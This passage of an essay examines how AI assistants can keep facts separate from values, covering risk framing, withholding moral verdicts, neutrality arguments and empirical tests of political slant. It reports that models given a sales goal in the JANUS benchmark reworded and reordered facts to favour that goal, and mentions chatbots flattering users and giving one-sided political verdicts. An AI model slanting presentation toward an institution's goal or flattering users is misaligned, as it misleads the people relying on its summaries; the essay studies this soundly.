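Giving both frames has better support. Druckman repeated the disease problem in 2001 with a sure option that said 200 people would be saved and 400 would die, and the framing effect disappeared. Kühberger points out that this version, unlike the original, contains both words ("saved" and "die") and both numbers, and either change could be responsible. This makes little difference for an assistant, because "90 of 100 patients survive the operation and 10 die" includes both. The legal literature has paid little attention to such wording. *Beyond Nudging*, a note in the *Yale Law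 Journal*, calls mixed framing understudied and uses the regulation of "percent fat-free" claims as its case study.

An assistant that gives both the survival and death rates still has to put one first. It could follow a fixed rule, such as always starting with the more common outcome, so that the order doesn't reflect its attitude. Framing every number both ways also becomes tiresome, so double frames are best kept for the figure the user's decision depends on.

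The standard advice for presenting risks is to give absolute numbers with a common denominator. In 2011 Elie Akl and colleagues reviewed 35 studies for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. They found that people were considerably more persuaded by a treatment when they read the relative reduction in risk rather than the absolute one, although they understood both about equally well. The denominator needs to stay the same because people tend to focus on the numerator. In a 1997 experiment by Kimihiko Yamagishi, participants rated a cancer that kills 1,286 of 10,000 people as riskier than one that kills 24.14 of 100, even though the second is almost twice as deadly.

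The choice of absolute number can also favor one side. One death in 10,000 sounds negligible, but in a country of 300 million people it means 30,000 deaths. Supporters of a safety rule will prefer to cite the national total, and opponents the individual risk. An assistant can give both when the question is about policy, but someone deciding whether to take a pill mainly needs the individual risk.

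Medicine has gone furthest with fixed templates. The American physicians Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin designed a "drug facts box", a one-page table that shows what happened to people who took a drug and people who didn't, with benefits and side effects in the same format. In their randomised trial, published in 2009, participants compared two heartburn drugs, one of which was clearly better. Of those given the boxes, 68 percent chose the better drug, compared with 31 percent of those given the summaries that drug advertisements normally carried.

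The Harding Center for Risk Literacy in Germany publishes similar boxes on screening. Its mammography box compares 1,000 women who had regular screening for about 11 years with 1,000 who did not. About 4 of the screened women and 5 of the unscreened women died of breast cancer, and about 100 of the screened women had a false alarm. "Screening cuts breast cancer deaths by 20 percent" describes the same difference in deaths, but the box also shows how many women that is and how many had false alarms.

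A template is useful because its author chooses the frame before knowing which side a particular set of numbers will help. For a tax change, an assistant could use a template that shows what households at three income levels pay now, what they would pay after the change, the difference in dollars and as a share of income, and the total revenue. The author would still have to pick the three incomes, and the mammography box would look different if it included a row for anxiety or covered 25 years.

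The author also has to define "now", which can matter more than anything else in the table. In June 2025 the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of American legislation, assessed the Senate's version of a large tax bill. Most of the tax cuts of 2017 were about to expire, and the bill extended them. The office estimated that the bill would add about $3.3 trillion to deficits over ten years compared with existing law, under which taxes would have risen, but would reduce deficits by about $0.5 trillion compared with keeping existing tax rates. Republican senators used the second baseline, and Democrats objected. An assistant can give both figures and explain in a sentence that the difference depends on whether keeping an expiring tax cut counts as a cost, though no format can settle which baseline is right.

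## Leaving out the verdict

An assistant can present the evidence on rent control fairly, covering both the tenants who stayed and the apartments that landlords took off the market, and the user may still ask, "So should my city do it?" Fact-value separation requires the assistant to leave that question unanswered. This is the easiest of the six steps to check, because anyone can see whether an answer ends in a recommendation. It is harder to tell whether withholding the recommendation helps the user, and how she will interpret its absence.

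### Reasons for stopping

OpenAI's main reason for leaving out the verdict is that people should form their own opinions, and it applies this to private life as well as politics. In one example from the 2025 Model Spec, a user has doubts about a partner and asks whether to break up. The approved reply begins "Only you can decide what's right for you" and asks when the user's feelings started to change. The rejected reply says yes, on the grounds that anyone who asks this question is in a relationship that is already over.

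The comparison makes the approved reply look better than it is, because the rejected verdict rests on two sentences of evidence. A friend who had listened for an hour could give a much better "yes", and the example doesn't explain what would be wrong with that. Newsroom America reports that in the 2026 edition, facilitating human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. People also learn to choose by hearing a well-argued opinion and disagreeing with it, so withholding a verdict isn't always the best way to strengthen that ability.

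A more political reason comes from the American philosopher John Rawls. He argued that reasonable people in a free society will always hold conflicting "comprehensive doctrines", his term for overall views about what is right and what makes a life good. In one of the senses he discussed, a state is neutral if it does nothing intended to favour one such doctrine over another. Fisher, Appel and colleagues argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) that the same principles bear on private companies that develop AI. On this view, an assistant shouldn't tell users whether a religious life is better than a secular one.

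However, Rawls's neutrality covers less than OpenAI's. He took sides on economic justice, arguing that inequalities are acceptable only if they benefit the worst-off. In a brief to the US Supreme Court published in 1997, he and five other philosophers argued that dying patients have a right to a doctor's help in ending their lives. They thought a government that takes no side on the meaning of death has to let patients decide. Neutrality between ways of life can therefore imply a verdict on a law, so an assistant that won't say whether euthanasia should be legal needs a different reason for not answering.

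The scale of AI is one reason for an assistant to leave out its verdict. Suppose ten million undecided voters each ask a friend about a referendum, and every friend has a one in twenty chance of winning the voter over. If the friends are evenly split, about 250,000 voters move in each direction and the result stays the same. If all ten million ask one assistant that is as persuasive as a friend, about 500,000 move in the same direction. The assistant might be wiser than the average friend, but if it is wrong, no opposing advice offsets its error. This is a good argument for withholding a verdict on referendums, but it is much weaker for break-ups, where each user decides only for herself.

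### Trusting someone else's moral judgment

Some philosophers think moral verdicts are a problem even when they come from one reliable friend. *Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) describes someone who wonders whether it is all right to eat meat. Nobody objects if she takes a friend's word that animals can suffer, but it seems odd if she takes the friend's word that eating them is wrong without asking why. Hills calls a moral claim that comes without reasons "pure moral testimony". The objection to relying on it is puzzling, because if the friend is right, the listener could gain knowledge by believing the friend.

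Hills's explanation is that a good person needs moral understanding as well as true beliefs. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation of why, give one in her own words, conclude from the reasons that the act is wrong, and do the same for similar cases. Being told that an act is wrong doesn't usually give her these abilities. If an assistant only tells a user that rent caps are unjust, she may adopt that opinion but still be unable to work out whether a cap on food prices is unjust too.

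Understanding also matters for what Hills calls morally worthy action, which is doing the right thing for the right reasons. If a shopkeeper gives correct change only because somebody told him to, he does the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right.

Hills doesn't conclude that everybody should always refuse moral testimony. Someone whose own judgment is badly biased may do better to follow another person's, much as someone who can't stop at one glass of wine shouldn't copy a moderate drinker. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) adds that the value of understanding doesn't show that people should reject testimony altogether, because it can be one stage of a longer inquiry in which they believe first and understand later.

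Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, denies that moral testimony has any special problem. In one of her examples, both sets of parents have offered to help pay for Tom and Sara's wedding, but Sara's parents are less wealthy and have offered less than half the cost. The couple wonder whether it would be fair to ask Tom's parents for the larger share, so they ask a friend whose judgment they trust. Asking the friend seems sensible. The couple could be biased because they would save money if the answer were yes, and the friend may be better at recognising unfairness, as an experienced doctor is better at reading an X-ray.

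Hills would reply that taking advice differs from deferring, because people who take advice examine it and make up their own minds. Sliwa thinks examining the advice can make their judgment worse. If Tom and Sara distrust their judgment because their own money is at stake, thinking more gives them another chance to talk themselves into the convenient answer.

Sliwa then looks for other explanations of the cases that seem odd. A man who phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his suit to save a drowning child is troubling because he doesn't already know. A woman who asks her mother to make every hard decision, so that she can blame her mother later, isn't looking for the truth. The person who asks about eating meat has a different problem. Thoughtful, well-informed people disagree about it, so another equally reliable friend might have told her the opposite. She would have the same problem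 if experts disagreed about whether a painting she owned was a Monet or a fake, so the trouble comes from the controversy rather than from morality.

Sliwa's defence therefore gives an assistant less freedom than it seems to. On euthanasia or rent control, she and Hills would both advise a user not to take a verdict on trust. They disagree about the wedding, and people often ask assistants about weddings, friendships and awkward emails. A model trained on many accounts of family quarrels, with no money at stake, could judge Tom and Sara's question well. But it would have to avoid flattering its users, as chatbots tend to do, because flattery would produce the "yes" that the couple should distrust.

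Hills's objection is also mainly to verdicts without reasons. It applies to "No, that would be unfair", but much less to the same verdict with an explanation that the couple can examine and reject. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* goes further and argues that testimony can be a source of moral understanding when speaker and listener cooperate. The contrast between facts and morals is a reason for assistants to explain their verdicts. It is a reason to withhold them only when the question is controversial.

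### What silence conveys

An assistant that follows OpenAI's rules will tell a user that slavery is wrong. If she then asks whether abortion should be legal and gets a list of perspectives, she can infer that the assistant treats abortion as a question on which reasonable people differ. That is a value judgment, and many people reject it. People who believe that abortion kills a child and people who believe that a ban forces women to give birth may both think the question is no more open than slavery.

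The same reasoning applies here as with the used cars whose owners could hide a mechanic's report. Each time the assistant gives a verdict on a question it considers settled, readers can infer more from its silence on other questions. It could avoid this by never giving a verdict on anything, but then it would have to treat the wrongness of genocide as a matter of perspective.

Careful wording can weaken the suggestion that a question is open because the response leaves out a verdict. "People disagree about this" is a descriptive claim that a poll can confirm, while "Reasonable people disagree about this" adds a judgment about those people. Anthropic lets Claude say that it has a view but prefers not to share it, which attributes its silence to its role rather than to how open the question is.

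Leaving out the verdict can create false balance even when every fact in an answer is right. Suppose a parent asks whether to vaccinate a child against measles. The assistant explains that the vaccine prevents nearly all cases and that serious side effects are very rare, then ends with "Ultimately, this is a personal decision that depends on your values." Nearly all parents want their children to stay healthy, so most of the disagreement about this vaccine is about facts. The ending implies that the evidence doesn't settle the question. Fisher and colleagues similarly warn that when a model presents opposing views as equals, users may think a weak position is more credible than it is.

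The rule against false balance is harder to apply when people really disagree about values. An assistant can count studies on measles, but it can't use studies to decide how much space to give the view that a city owes nothing to people who don't live there yet.

### Where OpenAI's model gives a verdict

The 2025 Model Spec calls for a plain answer when a question has "no moral ambiguity or valid opposing perspective". Besides slavery and genocide, it gives two lighter examples. Asked whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, the assistant should say "Yes, of course they should!" Asked whether it would be okay to misgender one person (refer to them by the wrong gender) to stop a nuclear war, it should say "Yes", and OpenAI rejects a reply that calls the question complex. In February 2024, people ridiculed Google's Gemini for saying that it would be wrong to misgender the former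 athlete Caitlyn Jenner even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, though Jenner herself said she wouldn't mind.

These verdicts are value judgments, even though they are easy to accept. The answer about nuclear war treats millions of deaths as worse than an insult, and a strict follower of Kant, who held that one must not lie even to a murderer, might hesitate to agree. Deciding that a question has no valid opposing perspective is also a value judgment. A question about transgender women in women's sports could have the same grammar as the one about tall people, and some campaigners on each side would say that the other has no valid perspective.

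One defence is that an assistant can give moral verdicts only where agreement is nearly universal. Whether people agree is a factual question, so the assistant wouldn't need to decide for itself which moral views are valid. It would call slavery wrong because almost everyone does, and give no verdict on euthanasia because opinion is divided.

Somebody still has to choose whose agreement counts and how much is enough. More than sixty countries punish sex between men, so a worldwide count would make it an open question whether sex between men is wrong, while a count in the Netherlands would not. The majority can also be wrong. An assistant that followed the majority in 1958 would have told interracial couples that their marriages were wrong, because a Gallup poll that year found that 4 percent of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people. In 2021 the figure was 94 percent.

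A list of human rights would have done better. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948, bans slavery and rejects racial limits on marriage. OpenAI's exception for "fundamental human rights violations" points to written standards like this, which don't change with each poll. But a company that relies on the declaration makes a value judgment by choosing it, and the declaration doesn't settle most current disputes, since both sides of the abortion debate appeal to human rights.

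Near-universal agreement is still useful for deciding when to include a verdict, because the verdict will offend almost nobody and users will hardly miss the chance to decide for themselves. These exceptions are uncontroversial, but they still depend on values.

Some of OpenAI's approved verdicts go beyond what people widely agree on. The question about celebrating Independence Day appears under the label "User asks for reassurance". "Absolutely!" is a safe reply, because hardly anybody thinks watching fireworks is wrong. But the answer also calls celebration "a meaningful way to honor history" and mentions sacrifices that made the country's freedoms possible. Some Americans have had reasons to withhold that praise. In 1852 Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, told an audience in Rochester that the Fourth of July was "yours, not mine".

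The same reply would be more obviously partisan in Australia, whose national day marks the arrival of a British fleet in 1788. Many Aboriginal people mourn on that day, and Australians argue every year about whether to move it. An assistant could tell an anxious user that it's fine to celebrate either holiday without telling her what the holiday means.

Another approved reply goes further. A user asks whether it is okay to read hardcore erotica with his wife, and the assistant says it is "perfectly okay" as long as both are comfortable. Many conservative Christians and Muslims would disagree, so OpenAI can't justify this verdict by near-universal agreement. The reply seems to rest on the liberal principle that adults may do what they like in private if it harms nobody. That principle is a good one for a product with customers of every faith, and a lecture would have been worse. But the assistant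 still gives a moral verdict on a disputed question, and OpenAI rejects the more reserved reply as "judgmental".

### Counsellors who tried not to advise

Genetic counsellors have withheld verdicts for far longer than AI companies have. They explain the risks of inherited disease to people who may have to decide whether to take a test, have a child or end a pregnancy. According to *Attitudes Towards Non-directiveness Among Medical Geneticists in Germany and Switzerland*, the principle of nondirectiveness took hold in the United States at the end of the 1960s. A nondirective counsellor helps patients reach their own decisions without guiding them towards an outcome chosen in advance. The profession wanted to protect patients' autonomy and distance itself from eugenics, the movement that had tried to control who had children.

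In a 1997 study, the psychologist Susan Michie and her colleagues coded the transcripts of 131 counselling consultations. They counted a statement as directive if it gave advice, expressed a view about the patient's behaviour, thoughts or emotions, or selectively encouraged some of them. The average consultation contained 5.8 pieces of advice, 5.8 evaluations and 1.7 reinforcing statements. Neither the counsellors, the patients nor the researchers, who used a rating scale, rated the sessions as uniformly nondirective.

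Michie and her colleagues used a broad definition, so their totals don't show how often a counsellor gave a verdict on the main decision. But they do show that values kept entering the conversations, even though the counsellors' professional ethos was to keep them out. *Professionals' views on providing personalized recurrence risks for de novo mutations* lists reasons to doubt that nondirectiveness is achievable, including the unequal relationship between counsellor and client and the unintended influence of framing. *The Directiveness that Dare Not Speak Its Name* reports that, of the 31 people who tried to define nondirectiveness in a survey of Polish clinical geneticists, 21 mentioned giving patients full and true information and 21 mentioned having no impact on their decisions. A counsellor can't always do both, because full information about a serious disease is bound to influence a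 decision about it.

Much of the pressure to give advice comes from patients. In *‘It’s a nightmare’*, experts in Germany and Switzerland describe talking to parents about sequencing a child's genome. The parents often asked, "What would you do?" Some experts never answered. Others answered when parents seemed helpless or had little time, and some described what other parents had chosen. Describing other parents' choices conveys only facts, but "Most parents in your position have the test" works as a recommendation.

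In *Applying and assessing the PEERS model on genetic counseling training in China*, trainees considered guidance crucial when they played patients but were reluctant to give any when they played professionals. Some said that in real clinics they gave openly directive advice, because families with disabled children get so little support. One described questioning why a patient would want to raise such a child. The trainee probably meant to be kind, but nondirectiveness exists to prevent this kind of verdict.

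An assistant has some advantages over a counsellor in withholding a verdict. It has no facial expression to reveal one, and its developer can train it to leave out recommendations far more consistently than a person could. But frightened people still need the same things, and a user who asks an assistant "What would you do?" after a diagnosis may have nobody else to ask.

### Is neutrality impossible?

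Fisher and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion than the history of counselling supports. They define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and argue that no AI system can achieve it. They give several reasons:

1. The ideal of neutrality itself favours certain values, such as tolerance and civility.
2. The political spectrum has no neutral point, because the moderate views between left and right are also political positions.
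3. Inaction favours whichever side is already stronger.
4. Nobody can establish that an action was neutral, because its consequences are uncertain and its intentions are hidden.
5. Models learn from biased data and biased raters, and their answers vary at random, so even a model that is neutral on average will sometimes give a slanted answer.

The argument works against neutrality about everything but is less convincing against neutrality between particular rivals. A football referee isn't neutral about whether players should follow the rules, but can be neutral between the two teams. Similarly, an assistant can value tolerance and take no side on rent control. Declining to take a position is also different from taking a moderate one, since a person who won't say whether the top tax rate should be 37 or 45 percent hasn't recommended 41 percent.

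The third reason concerns effects, whereas Rawls's definition concerns intentions. Rawls thought it was futile for a state to try to be neutral in its effects on which doctrines flourish. An assistant that says nothing about a referendum may well help the side with more money, but it hasn't tried to. If it were held responsible for every such effect, it would have to campaign for whichever side was losing. The fourth reason shows that neutrality is hard to verify, which doesn't make it impossible. The fifth describes defects that developers can reduce.

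Fisher and colleagues still want companies to aim for neutrality. They borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and propose techniques for approximating it. Approximation arguably makes sense even if no neutral point exists, because people can often tell which of two answers is more slanted without having seen a perfect one, much as they can tell which of two sticks is straighter without a ruler. So the argument shows that a company shouldn't advertise its assistant as neutral without qualification, but it can still say which positions it tries to be neutral between.

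Four of the techniques apply to single answers. Fisher and colleagues judge them by five criteria, and each fails at least two.

| Technique | Useful | Safe | Clear | Fair | Gives the user control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing to answer | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Avoiding the question with a related reply | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Presenting all reasonable views | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
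| Answering with a label that admits the bias | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |

These ratings are the researchers' judgments, not measurements. The second row matters most for fact-value separation because a fact-only answer to a "should" question would count as avoidance. In the researchers' example, a user asks what share of the budget should go to schools, and the model gives the current share, 30 percent. The user may take this fact as an endorsement.

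### Alternatives to stopping

Refusal is the worst of these options for most questions. It gives the user no information, and Fisher and colleagues point out that it could keep members of a minority from learning their rights. A model that refuses more often on one side's topics is also biased overall, even if each refusal looks fair.

The 2025 Model Spec approves an odd kind of reply that is similar to refusal. When a user insists that the assistant pick a side in a debate, the assistant flips an imaginary coin and answers "YES". A coin flip is neutral between the two sides, but a user who wanted advice would learn nothing from it.

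A more useful option is to put several verdicts side by side. On rent control, the assistant could give the conclusions of a tenants' organiser, a landlord and an economist who studies housing supply, each with reasons. Users can then compare the verdicts and argue with them. The assistant still has to decide whose verdicts are reasonable enough to include. Rawls deliberately left "reasonable" vague, but Stray's test of asking each side for its approval could help. The answer also gets long, and three tidy summaries can make people's opinions look more predictable than they are.

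The assistant can also give conditional advice. OpenAI's approved answer about dogs ends by suggesting adoption if the user wants to give a home to a dog in need, and a breeder if she needs, say, a hypoallergenic breed. Conditional advice works well there because the user knows whether she has allergies.

Rent control is a harder test. In the San Francisco estimates, covered tenants gained $2.9 billion, while higher rents cost current residents $1.7 billion and future residents $1.2 billion. Let w be how much a user values a dollar for a future resident compared with a dollar for a current one. In billions, the net benefit to renters is then

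2.9 − 1.7 − 1.2w = 1.2 × (1 − w).

The law comes out $1.2 billion ahead if w is 0 and $0.6 billion ahead if w is one half, and it breaks even if w is 1. The assistant could turn this into a conditional answer:

> If you think a city should put its current residents first, the evidence from San Francisco favours rent control, because people who had not yet moved there bore about two-fifths of the cost. If you count current and future residents equally, renters as a whole roughly broke even, and the case for rent control depends on other things, such as how much you value letting people stay in their neighbourhoods.

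The answer doesn't recommend anything, but it still reflects several choices. It counts only renters, giving no weight to the income that owners of the covered buildings lost or the higher rents that other landlords collected. Someone who believes that owners have a right to set their own rents won't find that view in either sentence. The answer also treats a dollar as equally valuable to a rich tenant and a poor one, and it compares rent control with doing nothing rather than with subsidizing tenants or building more homes. Finally, it ends with a point in the law's favour, "letting people stay in their neighbourhoods", where an opponent would have ended with the freedom to use one's own property.

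The assistant can fix some of this by adding a sentence about landlords and replacing the last example with one from each side. It can't add a condition for every value people hold, so it has to choose which values deserve one.

The word "if" also implies a judgment. "If you count current and future residents equally" makes fairness to newcomers sound like a preference, like wanting a hypoallergenic dog. Someone who thinks a city has a duty to newcomers believes the duty applies whether or not people care about it. The problem is clearer with slavery, where few people would accept "If you object to owning people, the evidence favours abolition" as an answer. Conditional advice is therefore best for questions where users may choose their aims, and for political disputes where each side will at least recognise its own aim in one of the conditions.

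In a labelled verdict, the assistant answers the question and states the values behind its answer. It might say, "I would vote against this, because I give future residents the same weight as current ones and I think subsidies would protect tenants with less harm to future residents. If you put current tenants first, voting for it probably makes more sense." This answers Weber's complaint about professors who use facts to convey a verdict without stating it, since the user knows she is hearing a verdict and can see which value to reject if she disagrees.

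Fisher and colleagues concede that the label doesn't cancel the verdict's influence, and the argument from scale still counts against giving a verdict on a referendum. The label may also be wrong, because a model's account of its own values can be as unreliable as its account of why it chose a word. Fisher and colleagues warn that asking a model to analyse its own bias could amplify the bias.

Both problems are smaller for a question like Tom and Sara's, where the reasons matter more than their source. An assistant could tell them that it is fair to ask Tom's parents for more, because people who can afford more can reasonably give more, as long as the couple makes it easy for his parents to say no. It could add that some families think fairness requires equal shares, and that the couple should be a little suspicious of an answer that saves them money. Tom and Sara would get the advice they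 asked for and could still decide that it is wrong.

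## How much slant remains in accurate AI answers, and what it does to readers

Readers can rarely tell from a single answer how a model chose, ordered and worded its facts, because they have nothing to compare it with. Researchers therefore collect many answers. Some change one part of a model's instructions and see how the text changes. Others ask several models the same political questions and have people or software score the replies.

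### The same facts with a sales target

The most tightly controlled test is JANUS, the benchmark that supplied the example of "just $8,900". Giannouris and colleagues wrote 160 fictional scenarios, 20 in each of eight areas such as finance, healthcare and law. In each scenario, someone faces a decision, such as whether to join a health plan, and the model has to summarise six facts, three that favour the choice an institution wants and three that count against it. The model has to work out for itself which facts favour that choice.

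Each model writes two summaries. For the neutral one, it is told to write a concise summary for the person deciding, using only the facts provided. For the other, it is given a role such as enrolment specialist and told that the summary is meant to increase enrolment in its programme. The facts and their order stay the same, and the second set of instructions doesn't include any request to hide or twist anything.

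Giannouris and colleagues then compare the two summaries. To measure selection, let f be the number of favourable facts in a summary and a the number of adverse ones. The score is

S = f/3 − a/3.

A summary with all six facts scores 0, and one that leaves out one adverse fact scores 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33. The effect of the goal is the goal-driven summary's score minus the neutral summary's score.

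Framing takes more judgment. A second model compares every mention of a fact with a plain statement of it. It gives the mention a score φ of 1 if the wording favours the institution's goal, 0 if the wording is neutral, and −1 if it works against the goal. For a summary with n mentions, the framing score is the average,

W = (φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ)/n,

and the effect is again the difference between the two summaries. If a summary mentions six facts plainly, and the goal-driven version changes only "$8,900" to "just $8,900", the framing score rises by 1/6, or about 0.17.

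The 12 model configurations, from OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, left out few facts. Neutral summaries included 99.3 percent of the favourable facts and 99.6 percent of the adverse ones, while summaries written with a goal included 98.9 and 98.5 percent. The share of summaries that left out at least one fact rose from 3 to 7 percent when there was a goal, but a check for missing facts alone would still have passed nearly all the summaries.

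The presentation changed much more. The framing shift averaged 0.202, or slightly more than one reworded fact in six, and was statistically significant for all 12 configurations. The goal also moved favourable facts earlier. A summary with all six facts contains nine pairs of one favourable and one adverse fact, and the share of pairs with the favourable fact first rose by an average of 0.106, or about one pair in nine. This shift in order was significant for 11 configurations. In seven, favourable facts also took up a significantly larger share of the words in the goal-driven summaries.

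Neither larger size nor reasoning reliably reduced framing shifts. DeepSeek v4 had the largest shift, 0.305, when it reasoned at length before answering, and 0.174 when it did not. GPT-5.4 Mini had the smallest, 0.146. Framing shifted most in summaries about the media, workplaces and finance and hardly at all in those about law, perhaps because legal writing in the training texts is more cautious than advertising.

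The measured size of the framing effect depends on which model judges it. Giannouris and colleagues used a small model, Qwen3-8B, whose judgments exactly matched a human check on 79 of 100 mentions. When they replaced it with a larger model for two of the 12 configurations, the measured shifts grew from 0.185 to 0.294 and from 0.234 to 0.315. The direction of the effect is therefore well supported, but its size is not reliable to two decimal places.

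To find out whether people notice the distortion, two annotators read the 25 pairs of summaries with the highest distortion scores and the 25 with the lowest. They saw all six facts but didn't know which summary in each pair had a goal behind it. In 56 percent of their judgments on the high-scoring pairs, and 14 percent on the low-scoring pairs, they said the goal-driven summary gave a more favourable impression than the evidence warranted. The score therefore tracks what readers notice, though loosely, since even the most distorted summaries often seemed fair enough to the annotators. Unlike a real customer, who has only the summary, they could check it against the facts.

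A simple instruction can also reduce the slant. Giannouris and colleagues kept the institution's goal but told the models to cover every fact and not to soften or amplify any benefit, cost or risk. This cut the framing shift by about two-thirds in both models they tried, from 0.185 to 0.065 in one and from 0.234 to 0.087 in the other. Both models were small, so larger ones may respond differently.

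JANUS measures change, so it can't show that the neutral summaries are neutral. A framing score that rises from −0.1 to 0.1 counts the same as one that rises from 0.3 to 0.5. In the health plan example, the neutral summary ends by warning that the plan's limits make costs "unpredictable", an evaluation that isn't in any of the six facts. In another scenario, a new pay system makes six changes, including giving raises to match the market once a year instead of twice. The neutral summary lists the changes and then adds that the update "aims to simplify and standardize" pay. The goal-driven summary has similar reassurances, so the pair receives a low score, although an employee might object to both.

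The test is also limited because it supplied the facts. An assistant answering a question about rent control has to choose from hundreds of facts, and a test with six doesn't measure how well it would choose. The 99 percent figure shows that models can copy a short list. Another limit is that fact-value separation concerns default answers, in which the assistant has no sales target.

### Tests of ordinary answers

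In June 2026 the *Washington Post* put political questions to the models behind six chatbots, without giving them a side to promote, and limited each answer to 30 words. A reporter then marked whether the answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both (Schaul 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* names the model versions, and Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* gives most of the percentages.

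| Model | Only left-leaning | Only right-leaning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% | 0% | 93% |

Many of the one-sided answers gave a verdict. GPT-5.5 endorsed higher taxes on the wealthy, single-payer healthcare and the abolition of the electoral college. These answers break OpenAI's rule against taking a stance, so the *Post* mostly measured how often models give verdicts, and much less how they slant answers without one.

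OpenAI and Google told the *Post* that they could not reproduce its findings. Anthropic objected that Claude usually has more room for context. That objection is reasonable, because a model limited to 30 words may have to choose between one clear argument and two vague ones, but Gemini fitted both sides into nearly every answer. The *Post* also asked every question five times, and the balance of left and right stayed about the same, so the results weren't due to chance.

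Grok is balanced only across its answers as a whole, although Mediaite calls it and Gemini the most balanced models by far. Nearly three-quarters of Grok's answers presented a single side, with almost as many purely right-leaning as purely left-leaning. Someone who asks one question sees only one answer, and if that answer is slanted, an opposite slant on another topic doesn't correct it for her.

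Gemini, which scored high, was the only model to offer an argument for using the American military to conquer territory for resources, and the *Post* counted this as covering both sides. The Decoder objects that on some topics the right-leaning position conflicts with scientific consensus or human rights, so a test that rewards two-sided answers can reward false balance.

The *Post* took its questions from a 2025 study by Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford, in which ordinary Americans compared anonymous AI answers against each other and judged their partisan slant. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 people made 180,126 evaluations of answers from 24 models on 30 topics.

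Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that people saw nearly all the models as leaning left on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans perceived a left-leaning slant in models from all eight companies, and Democrats perceived one in models from seven. This agreement makes it hard to dismiss the result as Republican suspicion of technology. The perceived slant of OpenAI's models was four times that of Google's. Models from xAI, which advertises a commitment to unbiased output, had the second-largest perceived slant.

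One answer, from an Alibaba model, argued that ending the death penalty "promotes fairness". It didn't mention victims' families or the possibility that executions deter crime. People saw it as left-leaning, and in this case both the verdict and the choice of considerations favored abolition. When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, people found the answers less slanted and of higher quality, and trusted them more. Hall told the *Post* that people preferred neutral answers even to answers that matched their own party.

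The neutral answers used words such as "balance", "complex" and "careful consideration" more often. A model could add such words to an answer without changing which facts it contains, and readers who don't know what the answer leaves out might still approve of it. Hall concedes that an answer people find neutral may be wrong and that a correct one may seem biased to them.

The largest of the three tests found the least slant. Before Sweden's September 2026 election, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) gave six models writing tasks in Swedish for *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*. They combined 107 policy proposals, such as introducing a wealth tax, with 77 tasks, such as writing an essay, a policy brief or a tweet. Each combination had a neutral, a positive and a negative version, for a total of 24,717 requests per model and 148,302 overall. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash,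 graded each text on a five-point scale from completely for the proposal to completely against it. The researchers had not yet finished checking these grades against human ones.

With the neutral requests, OpenAI's model wrote mostly balanced or descriptive texts on 77 of the 107 proposals. Grok 4.3 wrote mostly one-sided support on 50, and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 38. No model argued mainly against any proposal. Bruinsma and colleagues warn that this reflects the proposals' wording rather than general enthusiasm. One of their neutral requests was for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, and a writer who accepts it will naturally argue for the euro.

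Apart from Grok, the models on average supported both a proposal to introduce a third legal gender (0.83 on a scale from −2 to 2) and one to repeal Sweden's Gender Recognition Act (0.79). These demands come from opposite ends of Swedish politics, so the scores mostly reflect models writing what the request seemed to require. Grok opposed the third gender (−0.46), strongly supported the repeal (1.92), and took a harder line than the other models on migration and crime.

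Bruinsma and colleagues then compared the models with Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. All six models came closest to the Social Democrats, but the gaps between parties were not statistically significant. Chalmers University of Technology's press release, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), overstates the strength of this evidence. The parties' positions were all scored −2, −1, 1 or 2. A model that wrote a perfectly balanced text on every proposal would score 0 throughout and be closest to the party with the mildest opinions, whether that party was on the left or the right. A model that leaned left on climate and right on crime could also end up in the middle.

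### Why the tests disagree

OpenAI's models were the most slanted in the American tests and the most neutral in the Swedish one. The versions differed, as did the language and the length of the answers. But the three teams also counted different things, which a short invented answer makes clear:

> A wealth tax would raise money for schools and narrow the gap between rich and poor, though some economists warn that rich people would move their money abroad.

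The *Post* would classify this sentence as "both" because it contains a position from each side. The Swedish grader would have to choose between "balanced" and "mostly for". A reader in the study by Westwood and his colleagues might well see it as left-leaning, since it states two benefits as fact but attributes the only drawback to "some economists". JANUS would measure no distortion if the model wrote the same sentence with and without a goal.

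A fourth approach uses political quizzes. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots with quizzes designed to place people on a partisan scale. A quiz forces the model to take positions, which helps researchers study what it absorbed in training but reveals little about an assistant that normally declines to take any.

Of these tests, only JANUS restricts the answers to true statements, which matters because accuracy is still a problem. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study in which Forum AI asked four major chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36 percent of the answers about elections contained a factual error, and 90 percent failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. If every failure of accuracy was a factual error, then more than half of the answers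 about elections had no factual errors but failed on bias or choice of sources.

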